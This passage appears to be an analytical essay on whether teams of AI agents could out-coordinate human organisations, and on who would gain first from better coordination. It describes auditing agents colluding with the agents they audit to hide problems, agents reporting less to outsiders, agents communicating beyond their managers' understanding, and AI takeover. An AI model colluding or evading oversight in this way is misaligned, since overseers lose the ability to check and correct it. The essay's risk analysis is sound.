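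Companies are loose superorganisms because their employees look after their own interests. Employees can find other jobs if their company fails, whereas the parts of a cell die with the cell. The economist Robin Hanson argued that the difficulty of cooperation helps keep people safe from hostile machines, because the machines would also find it hard to cooperate with each other. Copies of one AI model with the same goal might not have this difficulty.

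Suppose that 10,000 people working together achieve as much as 100 people would if teamwork wasted nothing, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, and that AI agents are half as capable as a person but have an exponent of 0.9. Ten thousand agents would then achieve about twenty times as much as the 10,000 people. If the agents' exponent were 0.6, which is within the range Ord measured for current teams, they would achieve only about a quarter more than the people. So the danger Sotala described depends on agents becoming either much better at teamwork than they are now or far more numerous.

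In the discussion below the post *How might a co-operative explosion happen?*, one reader argued that a given amount of brain is more useful in one head than in several, because a person can easily solve problems that five cats never could. Another replied that no one person could have built the internet. The comparison with cats is probably too pessimistic about AI, since language models can already explain their ideas to one another.

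In a harder objection, about shared values, one reader quoted Hanson's observation that successful organisations achieve a lot of loyalty on a small scale and much less on a large one. Even perfect agreement about values doesn't guarantee good coordination. Copies can also disagree, since a perfect copy of a selfish person would care about itself, not the original. The same may be true of AI agents instructed to look after different users, so copies of one model working for Carla and Dev might bargain as hard as strangers would.

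Another reader argued that if loyalty matters so much, armies should do ordinary work better than companies, but armies hire companies for a lot of it. This suggests that cohesion has drawbacks, or at least isn't enough without the right skills. This evidence is less relevant to a direct struggle for power, which is what armies are for.

In *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, Ananthaswamy (2026) compares groups of agents with African termites, which are a few millimetres long and build nests six or seven metres high. Ananthaswamy asks whether any of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been likely to succeed alone.

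If AI agents cooperate best with other agents, the plan to have AI systems check one another may not work well. An auditing agent has to cooperate with people against the agent it audits, but it might help that agent hide the problem instead. Avalon's agents reported less to outsiders as their teamwork improved, though the teamwork may not have been the cause.

### Who gains first

These outcomes differ so much because they assume that different groups benefit from better coordination first.

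| Who gains first | What they could do with it | Effect on a later intelligence explosion | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public | Organise, compare evidence and bargain with companies and officials | More people have a say in how fast it goes | Groups use the same tools to obstruct or deceive one another |
| Governments | Monitor AI companies and negotiate with other states | Easier to slow down or regulate | Surveillance and rule by a few |
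| A few firms | Do research faster and run larger organisations | Starts sooner, mostly under private control | A race, with power concentrated in the winner |
| AI systems | Pursue goals together that people didn't choose | People may have little influence over it | Takeover, or gradual loss of control |

A few firms currently seem most likely to benefit first. AI companies have the best models and the strongest reason to get large teams of agents working. The public can already use capable AI systems, but people mostly use them individually, which doesn't help them coordinate with each other.

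The possible outcomes vary most for governments. A government that could verify an agreement with a rival might prevent a dangerous race, but it could also use much of the same monitoring equipment against its own citizens. Courts, elections and a free press would have to restrain the government, and strengthening them would be much easier before the equipment was in place than after.

The last two rows could also be hard to tell apart. A firm whose agents coordinated very well would look like the winner in its accounts and research results. But if its managers no longer understood what the agents were telling one another, the agents might have gained instead, and this would be even harder for outsiders to see than for the managers.

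*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading the world's data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and letting many parties keep their access to the best AI. This would make it harder for any one group to take over. But it could make a pause harder, because more parties would have to keep to it. If each party has an independent 95 percent chance of complying, three parties will all comply 86 percent of the time, and twenty only 36 percent.

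One compromise would let many people use advanced models but only a few organisations train new ones. A pause would then need only those organisations to agree. They would hold a lot of power, so the public would need a way to check on them that didn't run on the organisations' own systems.
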